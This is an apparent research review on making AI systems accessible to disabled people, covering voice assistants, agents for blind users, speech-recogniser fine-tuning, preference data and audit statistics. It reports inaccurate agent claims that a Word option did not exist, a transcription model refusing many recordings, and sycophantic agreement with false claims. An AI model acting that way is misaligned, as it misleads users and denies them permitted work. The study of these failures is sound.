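Each cell has so few people that the difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The individual accounts are more informative. A blind applicant taking a spoken English test saw stern warnings against having other programs open, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. A physically disabled applicant had to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face. They could not hold the phone or turn their head to the right, so they needed a caregiver's help. An autistic applicant thought the questions were "designed to weed out anyone who isn't neurotypical".

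The first two problems came from fixed rules about how to take the test, and a human interviewer could have quickly waived either rule. The duty to accommodate job applicants covers barriers of this kind. Like D.K., the deaf applicant in the complaint against Intuit, these people faced an automated process with no obvious way to make an exception.

However, people do not always prefer a human. For technical support that did not require private information, 60% of white and 52% of non-white participants preferred a human to a chatbot. When they had to share something like an account number, 73% of both disabled and non-disabled participants preferred a human. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the same foundation in which 60% preferred AI to a human for reading sensitive documents aloud, as long as it did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred AI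 if a technology company would receive the images. The option to reach a person is therefore valuable, but automatically transferring every disabled caller would be a mistake.

### Agents that act for blind users

An agent that operates a computer could greatly help blind people, because a screen reader speaks a window's contents one item at a time and finding an unfamiliar button can take minutes. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind screen-reader users an agent called OLLA for three weeks. The participants installed it on their own computers and used it during ordinary work in 12 programs, mostly Microsoft Office. OLLA ran on GPT-5 and reported its progress in a form that a screen reader could speak.

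The participants gave it 1,258 commands. It completed 52.5% of them, partly completed another 34% and made no valid progress on the rest. When it stopped partway, it had finished about two-thirds of the necessary steps on average. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5%. All of these models are older, and current ones would probably do better.

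The agent was good at simple commands such as changing a font, but it often failed when the right control was hidden behind a menu or dialog box. In about a quarter of its unsuccessful attempts, GPT-5 tried to use something that was not there, such as a button with an invented name. When one user asked for custom margins in Word, the agent wrongly reported that no such option existed. A sighted user could see that mistake by glancing at the menu, but a blind user might have to search the menus with a screen reader, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

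The success rate covers only the tasks people chose to delegate. Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying certain tasks after repeated failures. If people learn to avoid what an agent does badly, its success rate will rise even if the agent does not improve. In interviews, participants said they would like agents to explain unfamiliar screens, help them recover from errors and teach them how programs work, as well as automate tasks.

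An agent can also finish a task and still take a decision away from the user. In *Morae* (2025), four blind or low-vision people who had never used such agents tried one on everyday web tasks for a week. When told to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a shopping cart, the agent did so without mentioning that there were several flavours to choose from, which a sighted shopper would have seen on the page. The accommodation would be to pause and read out the options when the user's instruction fits more than one, as the researchers designed their own system to do.

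The 12 people in these two studies were all blind or had low vision. There seem to be no comparable field studies of agents used by people with aphasia, dysarthria or an intellectual disability.

### Safety filters

There is very little evidence on whether chatbots' safety filters misclassify atypical messages. No published field study seems to have measured how often filters block messages for being blunt, fragmented or oddly spelt.

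The nearest evidence is about social media. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) cites research in which disabled users felt that platforms had penalised them for answering trolls or had suppressed posts about disability. The moderation systems in those cases seem to have reacted to a post's subject or context, so the cases are weak evidence of how a chatbot's filter would treat unusual grammar.

Filters can also harm disabled users by restricting what they receive. A safety analyst at a large software company described a planned tool that would let blind people ask questions about images. A filter would stop it from describing pornography, among other things. The analyst thought the company should make an exception to its safety policy, because the policy denied blind users access to pictures that sighted users could already see. That argument is convincing for images the user could lawfully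 view.

Simply making filters more permissive for disabled users would be a poor accommodation, because weak safeguards can also do harm. Four participants in the foundation's survey reported safety problems when they used AI for mental health support, including dieting advice to someone with an eating disorder and support for delusions or suicidal thoughts. When another participant complained about chronic illness and disability, the chatbot responded with a question about whether they had heard of the "death positivity movement".

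### Why product teams miss these needs

The analyst's account comes from *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 25 people working on generative AI at that company, where they worked too. They recruited through internal email lists, some of them about accessibility, and through participants' suggestions, then chose the 25 from 81 people who responded. Volunteers probably care more about disability than their colleagues do, so the company as a whole may pay it less attention than these interviews suggest.

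Some disabled users were dropped from the data before anyone measured how well a product served them. One data scientist found that some speech recordings in a dataset were unintelligible. A colleague said they probably came from people with speech disabilities, but nobody could confirm this or had a plan for handling the recordings, so the team left them out. Suppose a speech recogniser has a word error rate of 5% for 98% of the speech and 60% for the other 2%. Leaving out that 2% lowers the average only from 6.1% to 5%, which looks like minor cleaning, but it removes everyone for whom the product fails.

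User testing can miss the same people. One manager's team aimed for 10% of participants to be disabled, or two people in a study of 20. In the foundation's survey, about 3% of disabled participants had a speech disability. If the two testers were drawn at random from a similar group, the chance that at least one had a speech disability would be about 6%. Another data scientist pointed out that people who cannot use a voice product may also be unable to report the problem through it.

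Safety reviews did not fill this gap. A safety analyst said that her team tested for gender, race and religion but that disability "was never a focus area". The company's accessibility guidelines covered problems such as missing captions, while its responsible AI guidelines were broader and had few examples about disability. A model that stereotypes disabled people could fall outside both. Even when staff noticed a problem, they often disagreed about who should pay to fix it. One manager compared an accessibility problem to a "hot potato" passed between hardware and software teams. Reorganisations and layoffs also removed the experts teams had relied on.

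In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) found similar problems beyond a single company. They interviewed 16 US researchers, designers and engineers who make chatbots, robots and other human-like systems. They recruited participants by contacting 154 professionals listed on employers' websites, and through community groups, social media and personal contacts. Twelve had not considered the accessibility needs of neurodivergent users, although some had provided for blind or colour-blind users. One participant explained, "we are machine learning people, not HCI people" (human-computer interaction).

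When the interviewers raised the subject, several participants guessed what neurodivergent people need. One thought they need "motivational behavior" from a robot. Another had left humour out, rather than making it optional, because some users might misunderstand it. Some regarded text-only conversation as robotic, although many autistic people prefer it. Six named their organisation's priorities as a barrier, so training individual engineers would solve only part of the problem.

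Academic research has a similar weakness. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech and found that fewer than 20% reported working with people who stutter or with speech therapists. Researchers increasingly rely on synthetic stuttered speech, even though survey respondents who stutter were very willing to donate recordings of their speech.

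### How common the failures are and what causes them

How researchers recruit participants can change even basic figures. Among people who stutter recruited through therapists' networks, about 42% did not use voice AI, but only 2 of the 61 in Apple's survey had never used a voice assistant. The questions differed slightly, but a gap this large probably also reflects who took part. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for everyone who stutters.

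Surveys of current users tend to miss the worst failures. Suppose a voice assistant fails badly for 40 of 100 people and half of those 40 give up on it. A survey of the 80 who remain would find a failure rate of 25% instead of 40%. Social media posts may make failures look more or less common than they are, since people are more likely to write about a striking success or failure than an ordinary one. People who find writing very hard may not post at all. In their study of memory, Taheri and colleagues partly addressed the absence of former users by inviting people who had stopped or reduced their use of assistants. But they recruited only through disability organisations and online groups.

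Researchers also can't easily tell whether atypical communication caused a particular failure. Mentra's chatbot might have invented a degree for anyone, and it probably gives many neurotypical applicants the same stock phrases. To find out, researchers would have to compare its letters for neurodivergent and neurotypical people with similar careers. OLLA might also have failed on nearly half of the commands if sighted people had given them. The foundation's survey has a non-disabled comparison group, but it relies on people's memories of different tasks on different devices.

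A company does not need to know the cause before making an adjustment, but the cause affects which remedy to choose. If an agent fails equally often for blind and sighted users, a special model for blind users would not help. But blind users still have to work harder to discover each failure, and the agent could reduce that effort by checking the result and reading out exactly what it changed and what it left undone.

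## Training models to accommodate

One new line of instructions may be enough to make an agent report its actions more clearly, but it will not help a recogniser transcribe someone with severe dysarthria. Developers can change a system in five places, which differ in cost and in who controls them:

| Place of the change | Who can make it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interface setting, such as pause length | The company running the service, or the user if the company offers the setting | Very little work, though replies may come later |
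| System prompt | The company running the service, or users through saved instructions | A few sentences, and some testing |
| Examples from the same user | The user, if the developer has trained the model to learn from them | A few recordings, and more computing for every request |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or anyone with an open model and suitable recordings | Hours of recordings from one person or hundreds of hours from many |
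| Preference data | The model's developer | Many paid judgements, and a risk of side effects for all users |

It makes sense to try changing settings and instructions before training a model. Apple's researchers greatly reduced cut-offs by changing one threshold, and explicit instructions reduced advice to mask, which a user profile had failed to do. But neither kind of change adapts a speech recogniser to how a particular person sounds.

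### Describing the speaker's condition

Some newer models accept written instructions along with audio, so a clinic could tell the model that a speaker has Parkinson's disease and a breathy, monotonous voice. This would be much cheaper than training. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They gave ten models 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, a University of Illinois collection of speech from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. The models transcribed each recording with only a basic instruction, with the speaker's diagnosis, and with fuller descriptions based on clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants and tremor.

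The descriptions changed the word error rate of four models by less than one percentage point. They made five others worse, including a Gemma model that reasons in writing before it answers, whose error rate rose by 20 points. The tenth, Audio Flamingo 3, seemed to improve from 49.5% to about 16%, but only because with the bare prompt it had often commented on the recording instead of transcribing it.

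When given clinical descriptions, another Gemma model refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings, up from 2.4%. It refused 52% of the recorded commands meant for a digital assistant, treating them as requests to itself rather than speech to transcribe.

Moure and colleagues then ran counterfactual controls on two models, Voxtral-Small and a small Gemma, to find the cause of the harm. They replaced the speaker's description with one of three texts: a different speaker's diagnosis and ratings, unrelated text of the same length, or general transcription instructions of the same length. Using the wrong speaker's description made no meaningful difference, and unrelated text did almost as much harm. General instructions did the least harm, so prompt length was not the cause. The models seem to have reacted to the presence of extra text that was not an instruction, without using what it said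 about the speaker.

Someone who tells such a model about their dysarthria, hoping that it will understand them better, therefore reveals sensitive health information for no benefit. Moure and colleagues recommend making clinical information optional and letting users control it.

### Giving the model examples of the same voice

Recordings of the speaker help much more than descriptions. In *The Universal Personalizer* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind put some of a person's recordings, with correct transcripts, into the prompt before the recording to be transcribed. Five examples lowered the word error rate of an adapted Gemini 2.5 Flash from 16.3% to 11.3%, and nineteen lowered it to 9.5%. Five examples from a different speaker raised it to 18.8%, so the model must have been using the sound of the voice.

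Agarwal and colleagues had to train the model to use the examples, so they fine-tuned it on prompts that each contained ten recordings from one speaker. Without that training, five examples lowered Gemini's word error rate only from 35.8% to 31.7%.

Once a developer has done this, each user needs to record only a few sentences, and the developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each of them. However, the model processes the examples again with every request, which makes it more expensive to run. Even with nineteen examples, its word error rate for people with severe dysarthria was still 26.7%. Recognisers trained separately for each user were also still somewhat more accurate, with an error rate of 11.3% against 13.9% on the same test recordings.

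### Fine-tuning on many speakers

Moure and colleagues also fine-tuned Voxtral-Small with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. The recordings came from 437 speakers, and the researchers tested the model only on speakers left out of its training data. Voxtral-Small's WER fell from 13.9% to 6.7%, and the small Gemma's fell from 30.2% to 20.4%.

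Another version of each model was fine-tuned with clinical descriptions as well as sound. This stopped the descriptions from making results worse, but the models learned little about how to use them, so the descriptions hardly helped. Voxtral-Small scored 6.6% with them, which was not significantly better, and it did equally well with another speaker's description. At two levels of detail, the small Gemma did about 0.4 points better with the right description than with the wrong one.

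The descriptions seemed more useful on the hardest sentences. On sentences where the version of Voxtral-Small trained on sound alone got more than 40% of the words wrong, adding a description lowered the word error rate (WER) by 11.7 points. On easy sentences, it made the transcripts slightly worse. Moure and colleagues calculated that a gate supplying the description only for hard sentences would lower the overall WER from 6.65% to 5.99%. But their gate identified hard sentences by checking the transcript against the correct words, which an assistant does not have. None of the substitutes they tried, such as disagreement between systems, recovered the gain.

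Part of that gain may also be an illusion, because any second attempt looks good on sentences chosen because the first attempt failed. Suppose two equally good recognisers each fail on 10% of sentences, and half of those failures are the same. Switching to the second recogniser whenever the first fails would cut failures to 5%, even though neither is better.

Public competitions give a broader picture of what fine-tuning can do. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first one, based on about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The best of 22 teams had a WER of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for the baseline, an unadapted version of Whisper. The leading teams all fine-tuned publicly available models. A later version of Whisper had a WER of 22.81%, so waiting for a newer general model would not have produced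 this improvement.

The organisers also scored how well each transcript preserved the speaker's meaning. One system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise", and another as "how to spell exercise". The second has a higher WER (40% against 20%), but an assistant could answer it correctly.

About three-quarters of the test speech in that competition came from people with Parkinson's disease, so the results show less about other conditions. The second competition has a more balanced range of speakers, and the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) says that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted it for its 2026 competition track. Under the project's rules, teams can also enter live recognisers, which the organisers judge on delay as well as accuracy. The main measure is now the character error rate, the share of characters that are wrong.

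*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes a speech recogniser entered by the company Eloky. It had a character error rate of 7.81% on the first hidden test set, against 15.26% for the official baseline. The live versions had error rates of about 8% on ordinary processors. For the faster live versions, the median delays before the first word and after the last added up to about 0.9 seconds. An assistant could therefore use a recogniser like this without making people wait much longer.

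Nguyen and colleagues also grouped new speakers by how well unadapted Whisper transcribed them. The table shows character error rates for one fine-tuned model on sentences that were not in its training data:

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Number of speakers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
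| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Fine-tuning removed the largest share of errors for the people whom speech recognisers transcribed least accurately, but nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also found that several other changes had no effect on average but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers.

Test sentences that also appear in the training data can make a recogniser seem more accurate than it is. For new speakers, the error rate was 2.58% on sentences that other people had said in training and 6.42% on sentences that weren't in the training data. Someone who says "turn on the bedroom light" every evening benefits from a recogniser trained on that phrase, but its score on such commands is a poor guide to how well it would transcribe a dictated email.

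### Fine-tuning on one person's voice

Paulo Condado, a researcher in Lisbon, has cerebral palsy and dysarthria. Strangers understand little of what he says, and he types slowly, so his conversations with them usually end quickly. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how he fine-tuned Whisper on his own speech. Fine-tuning reduced the larger Whisper model's word error rate on 100 new utterances from 30% to 12%. He then wrote a phone app that recognises what he says and repeats it in a synthetic voice.

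Condado and Lobo say that others could do the same with a few hours of transcribed recordings and a couple of days of computing on consumer hardware. They did all the processing on their own machines, so no company received the recordings, which reveal a disability. They published their instructions for other disabled people, families and carers. But Condado learned to program as a child, and many people who need such a recogniser would have to find someone to build it.

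The amount of speech needed depends on the speaker and on the task. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026), a German speaker with severe dysarthria read fairy tales aloud at home. The researchers then put a fine-tuned Whisper into a phone app, where the speaker could correct its mistakes. The table gives the WER for the fairy tales and for the speech that the speaker corrected in everyday use:

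| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Fairy tales | Everyday speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All available | 9.7% | 7.8% |

The rates above 100% mean that Whisper made more errors than there were words. For the last everyday figure, the researchers left the corrected speech out of the training data.

After 1.4 hours of recordings, the recogniser seemed to need little improvement on fairy tales but still got more than a third of everyday words wrong. Sixteen times as much recording improved the fairy-tale score by only 5 points but the everyday score by 22. A company that tested only read speech, such as the fairy tales, might therefore tell users to stop recording too early.

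The speaker said that recording took a lot of effort and long breaks, and would have been impossible without a tool for doing it at home. Personalisation therefore requires the most speech from people who find speaking hardest. The app reduces this problem because it is already useful while it collects corrections, and the speaker reported feeling more confident about talking. However, the app sends recordings to a server, whereas Condado kept his at home. Full fine-tuning also worked better than LoRA for this speaker, which makes training on a cheap computer harder.

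Conversation partners can do some of the correcting, as in *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a captioning system for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Its developers cite research in which most participants reached usable accuracy with three or four minutes of recordings. People with severe dysarthria may need far more. For *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues collected 33 hours of recordings from a Czech speaker whom untrained listeners cannot understand. Their recogniser made half as many character errors as the unadapted model. On isolated utterances, it was more accurate than the speaker's own assistants were on average.

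These studies are of single speakers willing to record for hours, so they show what is possible, not what a typical user would get. Starting from a model tuned to dysarthric speech in general may reduce the effort. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) found that personal fine-tuning was more efficient from that starting point but still critical. It would be sensible for the developer to train one general model on many atypical speakers, and for users to add their own recordings only if that model fails them.

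### Repairing the transcript

A company that cannot retrain its speech recogniser can use a language model to correct the transcripts. In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave language models the recogniser's five most likely transcripts of each sentence. The models kept the parts where the transcripts agreed and rewrote the rest. With instructions alone, one model left the average word error rate almost unchanged, at 13.7% compared with 13.6% before correction. Fine-tuning on about 31,000 examples lowered it to 11.8%.

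The fine-tuned model lowered the word error rate of faulty transcripts by 3.2 points but introduced errors into 0.3% of the words in perfect transcripts. If those effects stayed the same, repair would add more errors than it removed once about 91% of a user's words were in perfect transcripts (3.19 / (3.19 + 0.32) = 0.91). Someone with mild dysarthria might reach that level, so a company should not turn repair on for everyone.

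In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025), repair did much more damage. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease, then used it to correct transcripts from another collection of dysarthric speech. The word error rate rose from 10.8% to 20.0%. In one case, the recogniser had correctly transcribed "cub bear teased his papa", but the language model changed "teased" to "asked", probably because forms of "ask" were about 60 times more common in its training data.

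Giving the language model the recogniser's confidence in each word prevented most of this damage, but the resulting word error rate of 10.6% was hardly better than with no repair. For new sentences from the original collection on which the recogniser was less confident, repair with these confidence scores improved 24.3% of transcripts and made 12.0% worse.

When a language model corrects a transcript wrongly, the new mistake is harder to notice than the one it replaces. A user who sees "how many rafelles", an actual transcript from the study, knows at once that something is wrong. If the language model had changed this to "how many raffles" instead of the correct "how many refills", a pharmacy assistant might have treated it as a question about raffles. Moure and colleagues warn of this danger, which they call "hallucinated correction".

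Repair also depends on the transcript containing enough clues. *Re-Sonance* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that repairs transcripts of Mandarin speech and reads them out in a synthetic voice. The error rate fell from 21.6% to 13.7% for people with mild dysarthria and from 23.7% to 17.9% for people with moderate dysarthria, but rose slightly for people with severe dysarthria, from 83.8% to 84.4%. Listeners rated the synthetic speech for severely affected speakers 4.36 out of 5 for naturalness, yet only 6.1% of it matched what the speakers had meant. A stranger could easily assume that such fluent speech conveyed what the speaker meant.

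Twenty-three people who stutter tried Xu and colleagues' repair system and gave it good ratings, including an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping their original meaning. The system took about 3.8 seconds to process a passage of 50 to 100 words, which two participants thought might disrupt spontaneous conversation. Like Apple's deletion of repeated words, it can remove deliberate repetition. Xu and colleagues defend this on the grounds that listeners usually cannot tell deliberate repetition from a stutter, but the speaker can.

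About a third of the people Xu and colleagues interviewed beforehand wanted to compare the original text with the repaired version. An assistant could show both before it sends a message. For commands, it could keep the recogniser's best guesses and ask the user only if those guesses would lead to different actions, such as paying fifteen pounds or fifty.

### Rewarding accommodating answers

Better transcripts do not stop a model from talking down to people or burying them in text. Developers shape that kind of behaviour partly with preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with a record of which one a rater preferred. A separate reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The usual formula is:

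P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here P is the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer, and r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for the first answer gives about 88%. The reward model learns which answer won but not why, so whoever writes the pairs has to choose examples that make the reason clear.

The following procedure for teaching accommodation is a proposal.

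1. Collect a request from someone who communicates atypically, and confirm with them what they meant and what form of answer they need.
2. Write the same request in fluent language.
3. Ask a specialist to list the facts, warnings and choices that a good answer must cover.
4. Write a better answer that covers everything on the list in the form the person needs.
5. Write several worse answers, each with one main fault.

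Suppose a tenant in England with aphasia has asked for short sentences and types, "landlord say out friday. no paper. must go?" In fluent English, the tenant is asking whether they must leave on Friday because the landlord has told them to, with nothing in writing. A housing adviser lists two points: most tenants do not have to leave without a court order, but people who live with their landlord have much weaker protection.

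The better answer might be: "Probably not. For most tenants, only a court can order this. Does your landlord live in your home? Yes or no?" It could be paired with each of these:

| Worse answer | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Here is a packing list for Friday." | Guesses that the tenant has decided to leave |
| "Don't worry! Ask your carer to sort this out." | Patronises, and assumes there is a carer |
| "No. You can stay." | Oversimplifies by leaving out the exception |
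| Six paragraphs on housing law | Ignores the stated need |

The better answer is longer than three of the worse ones and shorter than the fourth. This variety matters because if the better answer were shorter in 900 of 1,000 pairs, a reward model could pick it correctly 90% of the time from length alone.

The training data should also include the fluent request from a user who has stated no need. A fuller answer could win there, so that the model learns to be brief only when someone needs brevity. Other pairs should keep the unusual wording but leave out the stated need. In those pairs, an answer should lose if it gives less information than the fluent writer would get. This would teach the first candidate rule, that unusual writing is not a sign of low ability.

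A trial would not be expensive. Pairing a better answer to each of 200 requests with four worse ones would give 800 pairs. Three raters judging every pair would make 2,400 judgements, which at two minutes each is 80 hours of paid work. Eight hundred pairs may be too few to change a large model's behaviour, but they would show whether raters can agree on which answer is better. A bank or charity could train an open model this way, but only the developer can train a closed one.

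### Who should write and rate the examples

Disabled people should write the requests, because invented errors are a poor imitation of real ones and only the writer can confirm what a message meant. They should also judge whether answers are readable and respectful, while specialists judge legal and medical accuracy. These ratings should be kept separate, because with a single overall rating, a pleasant answer that omits a needed warning might be rated highest.

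Raters will disagree, even if they share a diagnosis. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) had people label whether language was hostile to autistic people, and they often disagreed. Context changed how a sentence read, for example when the surrounding sentences showed that it referred to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. Rizvi also held a session in which the annotators helped simplify the labelling scheme. Preference raters should similarly see the whole conversation and be able to change the categories.

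A majority vote among raters can hide disagreement that the model ought to learn from. If 55% of autistic raters prefer a list and 45% prefer a paragraph, training on the majority's choice would teach the model to give a list to everyone who mentions autism. Keeping each rater's stated need with their choice would be better, because the model could then learn to give lists to people who ask for them.

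The rating task may need adjusting. Comparing two long answers side by side could be very hard for someone with aphasia or an intellectual disability. They might prefer to hear one answer at a time and say whether they could act on it. If the project accepts only people who can complete the standard task quickly, the model will learn the preferences of those who need accommodation least.

### Could accommodation turn into agreement?

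Accommodation requires a model to take people's word for what they need. A model trained to do that might also start agreeing with their false claims, a problem known as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studies three of its possible causes.

Ordinary preference data was a weak cause of models' agreeableness. In three public collections, the researchers took the share of cases where the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted the share where it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. It was often largest when the user was right, but there were exceptions. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, the difference was 23.4 points for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims.

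Accommodation data could be worse if the user were right in every example, because the model would never see a case in which accommodating someone meant disagreeing with them. Some preference pairs should therefore respond to a user who is mistaken. For example, if a tenant writes, "landlord say go. law say go too", an answer that corrects the mistake in short sentences should be ranked above a warm, readable answer that agrees.

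The wording of the scoring rules had a clearer effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small Llama model using scores that another model gave under those rules. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The model trained on them wrongly agreed 6.0 percentage points more often than one trained on rules favouring the opposite of supportiveness. The average gap was 3.0 points across 20 values that the researchers picked because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

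One set of rules rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". That is very close to honouring a stated need without proof. A tenant is the authority on whether they can follow six paragraphs, but not on whether the landlord needs a court order. The scoring could keep these apart:

r = s × (1 + f)

Here s is 1 if the answer covers everything on the specialist's list and accepts no false claim, and 0 otherwise, while f is a rating of its form from 0 to 1. A correct answer scores from 1 to 2, depending on its form. An answer that agrees with a mistake scores 0, however kind and readable it is. If the two scores were added, an agreeable wrong answer in perfect form would tie with a correct one in the worst form.

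User profiles had the largest effect. When the researchers placed a paragraph about the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed wrongly 7.0 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The users were invented and the questions were designed to invite wrongful agreement, so these figures do not estimate how often models agree wrongly in everyday use.

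Many accommodations rely on remembering something about the user, but few require a biography. A note such as "prefers short sentences" gives a model much less to agree with, although the study did not test such minimal profiles. Models also wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. If a model mistakes an autistic person's bluntness for unwillingness to be corrected, it might withhold a correction the person would have welcomed.

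## Auditing whether a model accommodates

Suppose 2% of a voice assistant's users have atypical speech. One version of the assistant fails on 20% of these users' requests and 4% of other users' requests, an average of 4.3%. A second version fails on 6% of each group's requests. A company that looked only at the average would release the first version. Looking only at the gap between groups would lead it to prefer the second, but would give it no reason to choose that version over a third that failed on 30% of each group's requests.

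Neither figure shows how the assistant responds when someone states a need. An audit has to compare what people get before and after they state one, and check what they lose as a result of the change.

### A test in four parts

The test proposed here extends the matched-pair test from two messages to four. Someone with aphasia asks a delivery company's assistant to move a parcel, then confirms to the auditors what they meant. The auditors write the same request in fluent English and add the same stated need to both versions:

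| Message | No stated need | With a stated need |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1. "I'm out on Tuesday. Please bring my parcel on Friday instead." | 3. The same, plus "Short sentences, please." |
| Atypical | 2. "parcel. tuesday no. friday home" | 4. The same, plus "short sentences please" |

For each message, the auditors record how often the assistant fails to do what the person wanted, F, and what share of the necessary information it gives, C. Here the necessary information might be the new date, the fee and the deadline for changing it again. Three figures follow, with the small numbers referring to the messages:

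initial gap = F₂ − F₁

remaining gap = F₄ − F₁

adjustment loss = C₁ − C₃

Suppose the results are:

| Message | Failures | Necessary information given |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Typical | 10% | 96% |
| 2. Atypical | 25% | 91% |
| 3. Typical, with need | 10% | 84% |
| 4. Atypical, with need | 13% | 83% |

The initial gap is 15 points and the remaining gap is 3, so stating the need helps a great deal. But the adjustment loss is 12 points. The assistant moves the parcel and writes in short sentences but sometimes leaves out the fee.

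The remaining gap compares message 4 with message 1 because message 1 gets the service most customers receive. Comparing message 4 with message 3 would hide a fault that made answers worse for anyone who stated a need. The adjustment loss uses the two typical messages because the assistant has no trouble understanding them, so any missing information probably results from the shortening.

The initial gap matters even if the remaining gap is zero, because some people do not know what to ask for. The initial gap corresponds roughly to the anticipatory duty, and the remaining gap to the duty owed to an individual.

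To make the results more reliable, auditors should also try adding a sentence that states no need, such as "I'm on my phone today", because Yildirim found that even a plain biography raised some models' refusal rates. They should send each message several times, since a model's answers vary. In a worked example in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), answering each question twice instead of once cut the variance of the average score by a third.

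Speech is harder to match than text. A person with dysarthria cannot say the same sentence without it, so the auditors would have to ask several typical speakers to record the confirmed wording. Their voices, microphones and rooms would also differ from the original speaker's.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose the true failure rate is 15% for atypical messages and 10% for typical ones. The auditors want an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. A standard formula gives the number of conversations they need in each group:

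n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The result is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680.

This assumes that the conversations are independent, as if each came from a different person. Twenty conversations with one person are not, because a recogniser tends to repeat its mistakes. Veterinary researchers have the same problem with cows from the same herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains the usual remedy, which is to multiply the sample by a "design effect":

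D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per speaker and ρ is the correlation between conversations with the same speaker. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.2, D is 4.8, and each group needs about 3,270 conversations from 164 speakers. Other choices of m give:

| Conversations per speaker | Conversations per group | Speakers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 680 | 680 |
| 5 | 1,230 | 246 |
| 20 | 3,270 | 164 |
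| 50 | 7,370 | 148 |

Recording more conversations from each speaker soon stops helping, because even with unlimited conversations the audit would need about 137 speakers in each group. That number assumes the correlation of 0.2, which a pilot study could check. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) also warn, in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, that the simple design effect relies on assumptions that do not always hold.

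Few studies of atypical speech are this large, but detecting a large gap takes far fewer people. About ten speakers per group would usually be enough for a gap as large as the one in Apple's cut-offs (23.8% against 3%). Small samples are much less useful for estimating a rate precisely. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, the test of voice agents on disfluent speech, has 100 recordings from 12 speakers. If the correlation were again 0.2, they would give about as much information as 40 independent recordings, and the best agent's score of 60% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points.

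The four-part test needs fewer people because it pairs each atypical message with a typical version of the same request. Suppose 6% of requests fail in both versions, 9% fail only in the atypical version and 4% fail only in the typical one. The failure rates are still 15% and 10%, but comparing the two versions request by request reduces the sample to about 400 pairs. With 20 pairs per person and the same correlation, the audit would need 1,920 pairs from 96 people.

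Researchers often ignore such correlations. Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test with many questions about each passage and found that it was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another recent analysis, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

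A small audit can also make a biased system look fair. If a system fails on 15 of 100 atypical messages and 10 of 100 typical ones, the difference is not statistically significant, but the true gap could be from about −4 to 14 percentage points. Auditors should decide beforehand how large a gap to tolerate, say 3 points, and pass the system only if the whole range lies below it.

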